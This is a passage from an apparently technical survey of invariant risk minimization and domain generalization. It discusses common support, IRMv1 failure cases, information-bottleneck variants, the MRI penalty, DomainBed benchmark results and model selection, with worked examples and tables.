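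Some interpolating classifiers do learn the core feature. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, study linear classifiers on the features of a pretrained network. The maximum-margin classifier relies more on features that vary a lot, because they need only small weights. *Whitening* removes this bias by transforming the features so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance.

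Holstege and colleagues prove that, in a model with more features than examples, the maximum-margin classifier on whitened data relies mainly on the core feature, even though it fits every label. Under the settings of their simulation, the formula shows that the core feature contributes about 0.97 to the score and the spurious feature about 0.02. On a pretrained image network, whitening raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 13.5 points, but it had no significant effect on MultiNLI, a text benchmark.

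This is compatible with the theorem of Wald and colleagues, which concerns different problems. In the model of Holstege and colleagues, the core feature predicts the label almost perfectly, and the spurious feature has an advantage because its scale is larger. Whitening removes that difference in scale. On Colored MNIST, colour predicts the training labels better than the digit does, so equalising the scales would not lead a classifier to favour the digit.

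## The view that common support is missing

Invariant learning can fail when environments cover different kinds of input, even with unlimited data, many environments and a model too small to memorise anything. If all the pictures from one country show snow and all those from another show grass, no picture from the first has a counterpart in the second, and a rule learned from both may fail on pictures of sand.

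"Common support" covers two requirements here. Overlap between training environments makes it possible to check whether a feature is invariant, because the check compares labels at feature values that occur in more than one environment. Overlap between training and test data makes the learned rule safe to apply, because a rule that fits every training value may still be wrong at new ones. Training environments can overlap completely with one another without overlapping with the test data at all.

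### Nothing to compare

Kamath and colleagues express the IRM constraint in terms of overlap. Let $\mathcal{Z}^e_\Phi$ be the set of values that the representation $\Phi$ takes in environment $e$. Under squared loss or cross-entropy, $\Phi$ is invariant exactly when every pair of environments satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}^{e_1}[Y \mid \Phi(X)=z] = \mathbb{E}^{e_2}[Y \mid \Phi(X)=z] \quad \text{for all } z \in \mathcal{Z}^{e_1}_\Phi \cap \mathcal{Z}^{e_2}_\Phi .$$

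With squared loss, the best prediction at $z$ in an environment is its average label at $z$, so one classifier can be optimal in both environments if their averages agree at every shared value. At a value that occurs in only one environment, the classifier can predict that environment's average. If the environments share no values, one classifier can therefore be optimal in both, whatever the labels are.

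A representation that encodes the environment therefore satisfies the invariance condition vacuously. Suppose that every image in the two-bit model also carries a camera's stamp, which differs between the training environments (0.25, 0.1) and (0.25, 0.2). A representation that keeps the stamp, the digit and the colour takes no value in both environments, so IRM can use the best predictor for each environment separately. When the digit bit is $+1$ and the colour bit is $-1$, the prediction is $-0.5$ with the first stamp and $-0.143$ with the second, so it has the same sign as the colour bit in both cases. The total training loss is 0.424, against 0.436 for ordinary ERM and 0.750 for the digit-only predictor, so IRM returns the predictor that uses the stamp. If the colour is reversed at test, the loss is 1.18 for images with the first stamp and 0.83 for images with the second, compared with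 0.5 for predicting zero throughout.

The other penalties do no better. The IRMv1 slope is zero in each environment, because the model uses the best predictor for each one. The V-REx penalty is positive, because the losses differ (0.161 and 0.264). But a model that can tell the environments apart can remove this penalty by making its losses equal. Multiplying its predictions in the first environment by 0.45 raises the loss there to 0.264, and the total loss of 0.527 is still well below the digit-only predictor's.

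A network can recognise a camera trap's location from almost any real image, without an added stamp, and complete images from two cameras never coincide. The images overlap only once the representation discards the background, and the IRM constraint does not reward discarding it.

One can penalise any trace of the environment in the representation. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) tests such a penalty on PACS, a benchmark of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. As the penalty's weight rose from 0 to 10, the accuracy of a probe trained to guess an image's source, given its class, fell towards chance. Moderate weights improved accuracy on an unseen source, but very large ones also removed information about the label. Requiring identical distributions across environments can even exclude the right features. In the earlier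 regression example, this requirement would reject the cause $X_1$, because its variance differs between environments.

### Photographs and sketches of birds

Ahuja, Wang and colleagues discuss overlap in an imaginary video call between two students, Eric and Irma, whom they borrow from the original IRM paper. Irma imagines one environment of bird photographs and another of bird sketches, and supposes the learner has a perfect representation of both. If the photographs and sketches still fall in very different parts of the representation space, she argues, IRM can offer no advantage over ERM, because there are no shared values at which to compare the labels. Irma suggests this lack of overlap as one reason why IRM has not beaten ERM on image benchmarks, in addition to the benchmarks' resemblance to covariate shift.

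She also suggests a test for the opposite case, in which the representations overlap strongly. If ERM models trained separately on the two environments disagree a lot, they are probably exploiting spurious features. The test is sensible, but its result depends on whether one compares the models' decisions or the strength of their predictions. In the two-bit model, models trained on (0.25, 0.1) and on (0.25, 0.2) both follow the colour whenever the bits disagree, so they choose the same label for every input and differ only in the strength of their predictions. Comparing their decisions alone would not reveal that both rely on colour.

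### Invariant only near the training data

In Rosenfeld and colleagues' theorem for nonlinear models, a predictor behaves well wherever there are training data and badly almost everywhere else. Their model has the same Gaussian features as before, including $d_e$ spurious ones, but the learner's input is now an arbitrary one-to-one function of the features instead of a linear mixture. In the simplified version, each spurious feature has variance 1.

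The proof constructs the predictor directly. It draws a ball around the mean of the spurious features for each class in each training environment. For inputs inside a ball, the representation keeps only the invariant features. For all other inputs it keeps everything, and the classifier on top has the weights that ERM would choose. A number $\epsilon > 1$ sets the size of the balls, and the share of training data that falls outside them is at most

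$$p_\epsilon = \exp\!\big(-d_e \min(\epsilon-1,\,(\epsilon-1)^2)/8\big).$$

With 100 spurious features and $\epsilon = 2$, about one example in 270,000 falls outside the balls, and the predictor is identical to the best invariant one on all the others. The gradient penalty is of order $p_\epsilon^2$ times a term that grows with $d_e$ and the size of the means, so it is practically zero. On the few examples outside the balls, the predictor has ERM's lower loss, so its objective value can even be lower than the invariant predictor's.

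Now take a test environment whose mean is at least $(\sqrt{\epsilon}+\delta)\sqrt{d_e}$ away from all the training means and their mirror images. Nearly all of its examples fall outside the balls, so the predictor matches ERM on all but a fraction

$$q = \frac{2E}{\sqrt{\pi}\,\delta}\, e^{-\delta^2}$$

of them, where $E$ is the number of training environments. With five environments and $\delta = 3$, $q$ is 0.0002. If the spurious features also reverse their relation to the label strongly enough, the error rate exceeds $0.975 - q$. (This last step assumes that the training environments are similar enough for ERM's weights to work reasonably well in each.)

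Strictly speaking, all these environments have the same support, because a Gaussian density is positive everywhere. The theorem therefore shows that shared support is not enough, and that the same regions must also contain a noticeable share of the data in each environment. Kamath and colleagues attribute the result to the environments barely overlapping, which lets the representation memorise them.

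The theorem proves that such a predictor exists, not that training would find it, and there is no obvious reason a neural network would learn a set of balls. But the data can hardly rule out such a predictor, because telling the two predictors apart would take a number of samples exponential in $d_e$, as Rosenfeld and colleagues note. They conclude that IRM generalises only to environments that resemble the training ones, where ERM would do just as well. That conclusion is too general, because in the two-bit model all four combinations of bits occur in every environment, and IRM succeeds on reversed colours where ERM fails.

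### Fully and partially informative features

*Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues, 2021) gives the most detailed treatment of overlap between training and test data. It starts from the puzzle that IRM does well on the original Colored MNIST but no better than ERM on the covariate-shift version, although colour is a misleading cue in both.

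Their explanation depends on how much the invariant features reveal about the label. Let $\Phi^*(X)$ be the invariant features of an input. They are *fully informative* if, in every environment,

$$Y^e \perp X^e \mid \Phi^*(X^e),$$

which means that once the invariant features are known, the rest of the input adds nothing about the label. They are *partially informative* if this fails in some environment. In the original Colored MNIST, the colour follows the label after a quarter of the labels have flipped, so it carries information about the flips that the digit lacks. The digit is therefore only partially informative. When people label photographs by looking at the animal, its shape is fully informative. An exception would be a photograph so blurred that the person labelling it relies on the background.

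IRM was built for partially informative features, where using the colour lowers the training loss but violates the constraint. Fully informative features remove this conflict, as a two-dimensional example from Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues makes clear. Let $x_{\text{inv}}$ be 1 for a cow's shape and 0 for a camel's, each with probability one half. The label equals $x_{\text{inv}}$. Let $x_{\text{spu}}$ be 1 for grass and 0 for sand, and let it agree with $x_{\text{inv}}$ with probability $p_e$, which is above one half and varies between environments. A linear classifier answers "cow" when

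$$w_{\text{inv}}\,x_{\text{inv}} + w_{\text{spu}}\,x_{\text{spu}} \ \ge\ \tfrac12\,(w_{\text{inv}} + w_{\text{spu}}).$$

When shape and background agree, the score differs from the threshold by $\tfrac12(w_{\text{inv}}+w_{\text{spu}})$, and when they disagree, by $\tfrac12(w_{\text{inv}}-w_{\text{spu}})$. Every classifier with $w_{\text{inv}} > |w_{\text{spu}}|$ is therefore right in all four cases. A new environment changes only how often each case occurs, so infinitely many environments would not rule out any of these classifiers. The IRM constraint doesn't rule them out either when the loss counts errors, since no classifier can improve on zero errors.

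The classifier can make mistakes when the background takes a new value. Suppose that $x_{\text{spu}}$ measures greenness and that the weights are 1 for shape and 0.9 for background, which puts the threshold at 0.95. In a country where the grass has a greenness of 1.1, a camel on grass scores 0.99 and the classifier calls it a cow. With a background weight of 0.1, the same mistake would require a greenness above 5.5, and only a weight of zero prevents it at every greenness.

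Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues prove a general version for linear classification. The label is determined by which side of a hyperplane the invariant features lie on, and may be flipped with a probability $q$ that is the same everywhere. They assume that the invariant features take no new values at test time and that a gap separates the two classes. If the spurious features also take no new values, both ERM and IRM succeed, even with classifiers that use the spurious features. If the spurious features can take new values, both methods fail.

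The positive half of this result requires the training data to contain every combination of animal and background, not just every background. If every cow in training stood on grass and every camel on sand, a classifier could ignore shape without making an error, and it would then fail on a cow standing on sand. *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (2025) extends the theorem beyond linear models and states the condition formally as the requirement that the joint support of the causal factors $Z_c$ and the spurious factors $Z_e$ be the whole of $\mathcal{Z}_c \times \mathcal{Z}_e$. The paper reasonably calls this condition impractical, since even twenty yes-or-no details of the background give more than a million combinations for each kind of animal.

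### When the invariant features themselves are new

Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues prove that no deterministic algorithm can guarantee success in classification if the invariant features can take values not seen in training. The proof assumes that the invariant features in training are bounded and lie some distance from the true boundary. Under these conditions, every such algorithm has an error above the unavoidable $q$ in some environment in the family.

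Like the argument about a single environment, this one uses two worlds that produce the same data. Suppose that animals have two invariant features. All the training animals of the first class lie within 0.5 of (2, 0), and all those of the second lie within 0.5 of (−2, 0). The true boundary could be the vertical axis or the diagonal y = x, since both separate the training animals perfectly. An animal at (0.5, 3) belongs to the first class if the boundary is vertical and to the second if it is diagonal, so any answer an algorithm gives is wrong in one of the two worlds. More samples or environments from the same two clusters would not help. Examples close to the boundary would narrow the choice, but the theorem assumes there are none.

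Linear regression avoids this problem because the slope can be estimated from its numerical labels, whereas a class label only indicates which side of the boundary an example is on. Suppose that $Y$ equals $2z$ plus noise, and that $z$ lies between 0 and 1 in training. The average label rises from 0 to 2 over that range, so the slope is 2 and the average at $z = 100$ must be 200. Now suppose that the label records only whether $z$ exceeds some threshold, and that the training values lie between 0 and 1 and between 3 and 4. Any threshold from 1 to 3 fits equally well.

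The original guarantee for IRM therefore needs no overlap between training and test data. Its condition on the training environments, linear general position, concerns averages of products of the variables, and data from a small region can satisfy it. But this depends on the function being linear. A curve observed only between 0 and 1 could have any shape outside that range, so nonlinear regression needs overlap or some other assumption about how the curve continues.

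### The information bottleneck

When only the spurious features take new values, one remedy is the *information bottleneck* principle, which is to compress the input as much as possible while keeping what is relevant to the label. One can measure compression by the representation's *entropy*, which is lower the less the representation varies. In the cow example with $p_e = 0.9$, a representation that keeps both shape and background has an entropy of 1.02 in natural units, and one that keeps either feature alone has 0.69. Of the two features, only shape predicts the label without errors on its own, so the most compressed representation without errors keeps shape alone.

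Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues apply the principle to the model's output. Among the predictors that satisfy the IRM constraint and have a low enough training loss, their method, IB-IRM, picks the one whose output has the lowest entropy. Dropping the IRM constraint gives IB-ERM. Entropy is hard to minimise directly, so they replace it with an upper bound. Of all continuous variables with a given variance, a Gaussian one has the highest entropy, and its entropy rises with its variance. The practical objective therefore penalises variance:

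$$\min_\Phi \sum_e \Big[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w|w=1.0} R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\|^2 + \gamma\,\mathrm{Var}(\Phi) \Big].$$

At $\lambda = 0$ this is IB-ERM, and at $\gamma = 0$ it is IRMv1.

The cow example shows why a variance penalty discourages the use of background. A classifier with a weight of 1 on shape and 0 on the background clears its threshold by 0.5 in every case. A classifier with a weight of 0.9 on the background needs a weight of 1.9 on shape to clear its threshold by the same margin when a cow stands on sand. With $p_e = 0.9$, the second classifier's output has a variance of 1.79, compared with 0.25 for the first, and it is no more accurate.

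In this simple example, ordinary gradient descent would also bring the background weight to zero, but very slowly. Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues prove that the penalty speeds this up. In one of their calculations, IB-ERM brings the ratio of the background weight to the shape weight below 0.001 while ERM's is still at least 0.09.

Compression is not enough when the invariant features are only partially informative. Suppose the label depends on two invariant bits, with some noise, while a single spurious bit copies the label with fewer errors in training. The spurious bit is more accurate and more compressed, so the bottleneck favours it. Only the invariance constraint can exclude the spurious bit, because that bit's error rate changes between environments. Other problems need both the bottleneck and the invariance constraint, for example when one spurious feature copies the invariant feature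 and another copies the noisy label.

The theoretical results fit into one table. A "yes" under overlap means that the result assumes no new values at test time.

| Task | Invariant features informative | Invariant overlap | Spurious overlap | ERM | IRM | IB-ERM | IB-IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | fully or partially | no | yes or no | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| Classification | fully | yes | no | fails | fails | works | works |
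| Classification | partially | yes | no | fails | fails | fails | works |
| Classification | fully | yes | yes | works | works | works | works |
| Classification | partially | yes | yes | fails | works | fails | works |
| Regression | fully | no | no | works | works | works | works |
| Regression | partially | no | no | fails | works | fails | works |

IRM improves on ERM only where the invariant features are partially informative, and in classification it also needs overlap in the spurious features. IB-IRM works in every row of the table except the one where success is impossible, so Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues recommend it to anyone who doesn't know whether their invariant features are fully or partially informative.

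The table omits some conditions. All the models are linear. For fully informative features, the proof that the bottleneck succeeds assumes that each spurious feature is a linear function of the invariant ones plus bounded noise. For partially informative features in regression, the proof requires more than $2d$ environments for $d$ inputs, so the bottleneck does not reduce the need for varied environments.

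### Six small tests

Aubin, Słowik and colleagues (2021), in *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery*, designed a set of problems simple enough to show exactly where a method fails. Each has five invariant and five spurious features and 10,000 examples per environment. At test time, they shuffle the spurious features between examples, so that only a predictor that ignores them can reach the lowest error. There are three basic problems:

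- a regression on causes and effects of the label, where the noise varies between environments
- a cows-and-camels problem, where shape determines the label but its numerical scale is a hundredth of the background's
- a "small margin" problem, where the invariant features predict the label with some errors and the spurious ones predict it almost perfectly, in a different direction in each environment

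Each problem also has a scrambled version, which rotates the inputs so that no single input is purely invariant or spurious. Aubin and colleagues tested ERM, IRMv1 and two other methods with three environments. Only IRMv1 and one other method came close to an "oracle" trained with the spurious features shuffled, and they did so only on the regression problem.

Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues then ran their methods on the same tests. The first row of the table gives mean squared error and the other rows give the share of wrong answers, all for the unscrambled versions of the tests.

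| Problem | Environments | ERM | IRM | IB-ERM | IB-IRM | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 3 | 13.36 | 11.15 | 12.96 | 11.68 | 10.42 |
| Cows and camels | 3 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Cows and camels | 6 | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.00 |
| Small margin | 3 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.01 |
| Small margin | 6 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.01 |

IB-ERM almost perfectly solves the cows-and-camels problem, which has fully informative features. IB-IRM, which should work whether features are fully or partially informative, solves it with three environments but not with six. In practice, tuning its two penalty weights can miss a good combination. The small-margin problem has partially informative features, and no method solves it with three environments. With six, one more than the number of spurious features, IRM improves the most. This agrees with the threshold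 that Rosenfeld and colleagues derived for linear models.

The success on cows and camels is weaker evidence about support than it seems, because the training and test data overlap. Between 1 and 5 per cent of the training animals stand on the wrong background, which amounts to hundreds of examples per environment, and shuffling creates no new background values. According to the theorem, a classifier that truly minimised the number of training errors would therefore succeed without a bottleneck. ERM fails here because of the scales of the features. Aubin and colleagues point out that a classifier needs very large weights to use the shape features, and that gradient descent is slow to reach them. A penalty on the variance of the output doesn't discourage large weights on small features, so it helps with this problem too.

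A better test of missing support uses photographs of ten kinds of object, with background colours at test that never occur in training. ERM reached an accuracy of 22.7 per cent, IRM 18.5, IB-IRM 25.1 and IB-ERM 31.7. The bottleneck improves both ERM and IRM, but most answers are still wrong. On camera-trap pictures from a new location, IB-ERM scored 56.4 per cent and ERM 49.8, with a spread of 4.4 points between ERM's runs. On a ten-digit version of Colored MNIST with fully informative digits, IB-ERM raised accuracy from 60.3 to 71.8 per cent, while a network trained without the colour clue reached 99.0.

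On the original Colored MNIST, IB-IRM scored 67.7 per cent and IRM 67.0, but Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues had chosen the penalty weights using data from the test environment. When they chose the weights using only training environments, all four methods scored below 20 per cent. They acknowledge that criticisms of the IRMv1 penalty and its tuning apply to their method too. They consider the extension to nonlinear mixtures unsolved, because it would first require recovering the underlying features from the inputs, and that requires strong assumptions about how the features depend on one another.

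### Why small samples make overlap disappear

A shortage of support and a shortage of samples are different problems in principle. *Hierarchical Domain Generalization* (2026) separates them with two theorems about learning from a countably infinite set of inputs. If every input has a positive probability in training and there are finitely many candidate rules, one finite sample size is enough whichever rule is true. This is because any two candidates disagree on some set of inputs, and a large enough sample will probably contain an example from each of these sets. But if some inputs never occur in training, there are cases where every learner fails at every sample size, even though infinitely many other inputs do occur.

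The sample size in the positive result depends on the rarest disagreement between candidates. Suppose there are $k$ pairs of candidates, and the least likely set on which a pair disagrees has probability $\eta$. Then about $\ln(k/\delta)/\eta$ examples reveal every disagreement with probability $1-\delta$. Ten candidates form 45 pairs, so with $\eta = 0.001$ and 95 per cent confidence, about 6,800 examples are needed. With only 50 examples, most of the disagreements might not appear in the data, which would then look the same as if the support were missing.

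Overlap between training environments can also be missing from a small sample. Suppose that 1 per cent of the cows in one environment stand on sand, and 5 per cent in another. The two environments have the same support, but with 50 pictures of cows from each, the chance that both collections contain a cow on sand is only 36 per cent. With 500 from each, the chance rises to 99 per cent.

More detailed representations need far more data. With twenty independent yes-or-no features, each equally likely to have either value, two samples of 50 examples have a 0.2 per cent chance of sharing even one combination of values, and two samples of 1,000 share about one on average. With continuous features, two samples practically never share an exact value, so the condition of equal average labels would exclude nothing. IRMv1 can still learn something from such data because it tests only whether the predictions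 have the right overall scale, and this test pools examples with different feature values.

The number of possible comparisons also depends on the representation. A representation that keeps only the digit bit has two values, and both occur in almost any sample, but if it keeps every detail of the background, two small samples will have hardly any values in common. Strict invariance therefore constrains the most detailed representations least, and these are also the most likely to contain spurious features.

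### Measuring overlap

One way to measure overlap is to train a classifier to tell two datasets apart. Examples that it cannot assign with confidence lie where the datasets overlap. *ODD* (2025) uses this idea to estimate how well an existing model will perform on new data. It builds on a method that trains a second model, a critic, to agree with the existing model on the original data but disagree with it on the new data. The more the critic can disagree, the worse the existing model might be. *ODD* discounts disagreement on new examples that resemble the original ones, using the probabilities from a small classifier that separates the two datasets. This made the estimated performance bounds more accurate.

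*ODD* also warns that these probabilities may not measure overlap well. They depend on the representation and on whether the classifier overfits or underfits. An overfitted classifier can separate two small samples from the same distribution, which makes the overlap look smaller than it is, while an underfitted one makes it look larger. In some cases the discount made the estimates worse, and *ODD* suggests that the classifier may have overestimated the overlap. A more reliable measure would require estimating both probability densities, which is hard for high-dimensional data such as images, and even harder with only a few dozen examples.

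## The view that the penalty itself is at fault

Sceptics think the penalty itself is at fault, not just the similar environments, small samples, large models or missing overlap discussed so far. They can point to a problem where IRMv1 relies on the spurious feature more than ERM does, even with unlimited data and fully overlapping environments. They can also point to a large benchmark on which carefully tuned ERM did as well as the methods designed to beat it.

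### A failure with unlimited data

Kamath and colleagues produced the failure by lowering the digit's error rate in the two-bit model from 0.25 to 0.1 and setting the colour's error rate to 0.2 in one training environment and 0.25 in the other. The task should be easier with these settings, because the digit is now more reliable than the colour as well as invariant. In the table, "practical IRM" is the predictor that IRMv1 approaches as $\lambda$ grows. It has the lowest training loss of all predictors whose slope is zero in every training environment.

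| | ERM | Full IRM | Practical IRM | Always zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction for digit +1, colour +1 | 0.938 | 0.8 | 0.956 | 0 |
| Prediction for digit +1, colour −1 | 0.446 | 0.8 | 0.294 | 0 |
| Loss in (0.1, 0.2) | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.5 |
| Loss in (0.1, 0.25) | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.5 |
| Test loss in (0.1, 0.9) | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.5 |

(The published test loss for ERM seems slightly too low, since the listed predictions give 0.30. The ranking is the same either way.)

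Full IRM finds the digit-only predictor, but practical IRM does worse than ERM at test time. As $\lambda$ rises from zero, the IRMv1 solution moves smoothly from the ERM predictor to the practical IRM predictor, so a stronger penalty makes the solution rely more on colour.

A little algebra shows why. Take a predictor $w_1X_1 + w_2X_2$, and let $b = 1-2p_e$ measure how closely the colour follows the label in an environment. The IRMv1 slope there is

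$$w_1^2 + w_2^2 - 0.8\,w_1 + b\,w_2\,(1.6\,w_1 - 1).$$

The slope can be zero at two different values of $b$ only if the last term vanishes, which requires $w_2 = 0$ or $w_1 = 0.625$. With the original digit error rate of 0.25, the second option had no real solution. At the lower rate it has one, with $w_2 = 0.331$, and this is the practical IRM predictor. The slope is the difference between the average squared output and the average product of output and label. Both fall when the colour becomes less reliable, and at $w_1 = 0.625$ they fall by the same amount, so the slope stays at zero while the loss rises. Such a solution exists whenever the digit's error rate is below about 0.146.

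Adding training environments need not help. Kamath and colleagues note that practical IRM returns the same predictor however many environments are added, as long as their colour error rates are below 0.28. This wrong predictor has zero slope in all of them and a lower loss than the digit-only predictor. Its loss stays lower until the colour's average error rate reaches about 0.29. Adding an environment where colour misleads could therefore make IRM choose the digit-only predictor, but only by raising the wrong predictor's training loss, since the penalty would still be zero.

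All the predictors in the table except the zero one still follow the digit when the bits disagree, so they classify 90 per cent of the test examples correctly and differ only in confidence. The extra solution follows the digit at any digit error rate in this model, because its digit weight is at least 0.5 and its colour weight is at most 0.5. V-REx also avoids the problem. Its penalty vanishes only if $w_2 = 0$ or $w_1 = 1.25$, and setting $w_1 = 1.25$ gives a higher training loss than the digit-only predictor. The example is therefore evidence against IRMv1's way of measuring invariance, not against every invariance penalty.

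The failure appeared only partly when Kamath and colleagues trained neural networks on Colored MNIST with 100 randomly chosen settings. IRMv1 clearly beat ERM in test loss with the original error rates, but the two methods did about equally well with the altered rates.

Full IRM can also fail, though less badly. In another example from Kamath and colleagues, two features each have an invariant relation to the label, but one is informative more often in the training environments than elsewhere. IRM selects that feature because it gives a lower training loss. In other environments, the selected feature's loss can rise to almost 0.50, while the other feature's stays at 0.47.

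### Comparing environments directly

Huh and Baidya (2022), in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found*, trace the failure of IRMv1 to an indirect comparison. Under squared loss, the full IRM constraint requires that, among inputs with output $o$, the average label equals $o$. That target is the same in every environment, so environments that meet it also agree with one another. IRMv1 tests only an averaged version,

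$$\mathbb{E}[f(X^e)\,Y^e] = \mathbb{E}[f(X^e)^2],$$

in which both sides can change with the environment. Each environment can satisfy its own equation without agreeing with any other.

Huh and Baidya propose a condition they call MRI, for "Mirror Reflected IRM". It requires that the average output for a given label be the same in every environment. The practical form, MRI-v1, requires only that

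$$\mathbb{E}[f(X^{1})\,Y^{1}] = \mathbb{E}[f(X^{2})\,Y^{2}]$$

for any two environments. In the example from Kamath and colleagues, this means $0.8w_1 + 0.6w_2 = 0.8w_1 + 0.5w_2$, so the colour's weight must be zero. The lowest loss then gives the digit a weight of 0.8, which is the right answer.

For linear models, Huh and Baidya prove that MRI-v1 removes all spurious features if there are more environments than spurious features and the environments are in general position. Rosenfeld and colleagues found the same threshold for IRM, although the new proof doesn't need Gaussian features. A better penalty therefore doesn't reduce the number of environments needed here. With one environment, MRI-v1 reduces to ERM because there are no other environments to equate it with.

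The experiments tested both conditions, enforcing them either with the usual penalty at a large weight or with the augmented Lagrangian method. The latter adds a term that grows as violations accumulate, so it can work with a moderate weight. The first task uses images of two overlaid wave patterns, where the orientation of the coarse pattern is the invariant feature and that of the fine pattern is spurious. The last column shows results for a version of Colored MNIST with a digit error rate of 0.1. The entries are test accuracies in per cent.

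| Method | Wave patterns | Colored MNIST | Colored MNIST, reliable digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 50 | 10 | 80 |
| IRMv1, usual penalty | 52 | 23 | 52 |
| IRMv1, augmented Lagrangian | 77 | 66 | 91 |
| MRI-v1, usual penalty | 85 | 63 | 86 |
| MRI-v1, augmented Lagrangian | 86 | 65 | 90 |
| ERM without the spurious clue | 86 | 74 | 94 |

With the better enforcement method, IRMv1 matches MRI-v1 in accuracy on both versions of Colored MNIST. Their losses differ, however. With the reliable digit, the test loss was 0.47 for IRMv1 and 0.29 for MRI-v1, compared with 0.24 without the colour clue. As in the two-bit model, a network can rely on colour enough to distort its confidence without changing many decisions.

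With the usual penalty, IRMv1 often drove the network to predict zero for everything. *From Objectives to What Models Learn* (2026) helps explain this by expanding the penalties for small weights. To leading order, the IRMv1 penalty depends on the average squared strength of a feature's association with the label, so it penalizes invariant features too. In the two-bit example, a digit-only predictor with weight $w$ has a penalty of $w^2(w-0.8)^2$ in each environment. This is zero at 0 and at 0.8 but positive in between, so with a large $\lambda$, training that starts near zero can get stuck there. If the environments have equal losses at the start, the leading term for V-REx depends instead on how much the association varies between environments, which is zero for an invariant feature.

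Unlike IRM, MRI assumes that the labels have the same distribution in every environment. If cows are more common in one country than in another, the right predictor may violate MRI's condition. Huh and Baidya found that neither MRI nor IRM performed significantly better than ERM on two photographic benchmarks, one of them the camera-trap images. They attribute this to poor overlap between the environments.

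### 58,000 trained models

The broadest evidence for the sceptics comes from *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2021), by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, two of the four people who proposed IRM. They built DomainBed, a test suite of seven image datasets, each with several environments, and used it to compare fourteen methods under identical conditions. For each method and each choice of test environment, they tried 20 random combinations of training settings. They repeated the whole study three times, training 58,000 models in all.

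They then chose among the 20 models by three rules. Training-environment validation picks the model that does best on held-out examples from the training environments. Leave-one-out validation trains on all but one of the training environments, tests on the remaining one, and averages the results over each choice of held-out environment. The third rule uses examples from the test environment. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not accept this rule as a valid way to compare methods, but it shows what better selection might achieve. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

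| Data and selection rule | ERM | IRM | V-REx | CORAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All seven datasets, training environments | 66.6 | 65.4 | 65.6 | 67.5 |
| All seven datasets, leave-one-out | 63.2 | 62.0 | 60.6 | 65.0 |
| All seven datasets, test environment | 68.7 | 66.9 | 68.2 | 69.2 |
| Colored MNIST, training environments | 51.5 | 52.0 | 51.8 | 51.5 |
| Colored MNIST, leave-one-out | 36.7 | 40.3 | 36.9 | 39.7 |
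| Colored MNIST, test environment | 57.8 | 67.7 | 67.0 | 58.6 |

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that no method beats ERM by more than one point, although in their table CORAL leads it by 1.8 points under leave-one-out validation. They found no statistically significant improvement over ERM. The choice of network mattered more than the choice of method. Replacing an 18-layer pretrained network with a 50-layer one raised ERM's accuracy by about 3.7 points on the five datasets of real images.

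IRM's average was 1.2 points below ERM's under the first rule, and the DomainNet dataset alone accounts for 1.0 of those points. On the camera-trap images, IRM scored 47.6 per cent and ERM 46.1, a difference within the margin of error. The results don't show that penalties generally do harm, and many of the methods can behave like ERM if their penalty weight is set close to zero. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz stress that a negative result of this kind applies only to the setting they tested.

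### Choosing settings without the test environment

On Colored MNIST, the results depend heavily on which of the three selection rules is used. IRM and V-REx beat ERM by more than nine points when models are selected using the test environment, but by at most half a point with training-environment validation. The random searches therefore produced good predictors, but the permissible selection rules did not select them.

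In the two-bit model with the original error rates, a classifier that follows the colour is right on 85 per cent of held-out examples from the two training environments, while one that follows the digit is right on 75 per cent. Selecting the more accurate classifier therefore undoes whatever the penalty has achieved. Leave-one-out validation also favours colour, which gives 90 or 80 per cent accuracy in the held-out environment, compared with 75 per cent for the digit.

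Choosing $\lambda$ is hardest when there are few environments. A dataset with one environment has none to hold out, and holding out one of two leaves a single training environment, where IRMv1 and V-REx both reduce to ERM whatever the value of $\lambda$. The held-out results therefore can't be used to choose $\lambda$ for training on both. More environments help, but if a dataset has only just enough to rule out the spurious features, every leave-one-out run has too few.

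Small samples also make validation accuracy noisy. DomainBed sets aside a fifth of the data for validation, so with 50 examples from each of two environments, the validation set has 20 examples. The standard error of an accuracy estimate is then about nine percentage points, nearly as large as the ten-point difference between predicting from the colour and predicting from the digit.

Some of IRM's early promise came from avoiding this problem, because Arjovsky and colleagues used the test environment to tune IRMv1 but, according to Kamath and colleagues, chose the settings for ERM arbitrarily. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz consider a method incomplete without its own selection rule. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook-style treatment, draws a similar lesson from benchmark studies: the choice of method may be no more important than how researchers select their models, what the data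 cover and whether every method gets the same amount of tuning.

### Sentiment and punctuation

Text experiments show how well a penalty can work when researchers control the spurious feature. In *An Empirical Study of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Choe, Ham and Park (2020) adapted Colored MNIST to sentences labelled by sentiment. They flipped a quarter of the labels. In the training data, they ended most positive sentences with a full stop and most negative ones with an exclamation mark. The punctuation disagreed with the label 20 per cent of the time in one training environment, 10 per cent in the other and 90 per cent at test.

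ERM's test accuracy was 30.4 per cent. IRMv1 scored 61.4 per cent, almost matching the 61.5 per cent of a model trained without the misleading punctuation. However, there was little to learn. The model averaged word vectors and ignored word order, and always guessing the more common class would have scored 52.2 per cent. Training also used about 67,000 sentences, so the result doesn't show how IRMv1 performs with small samples.

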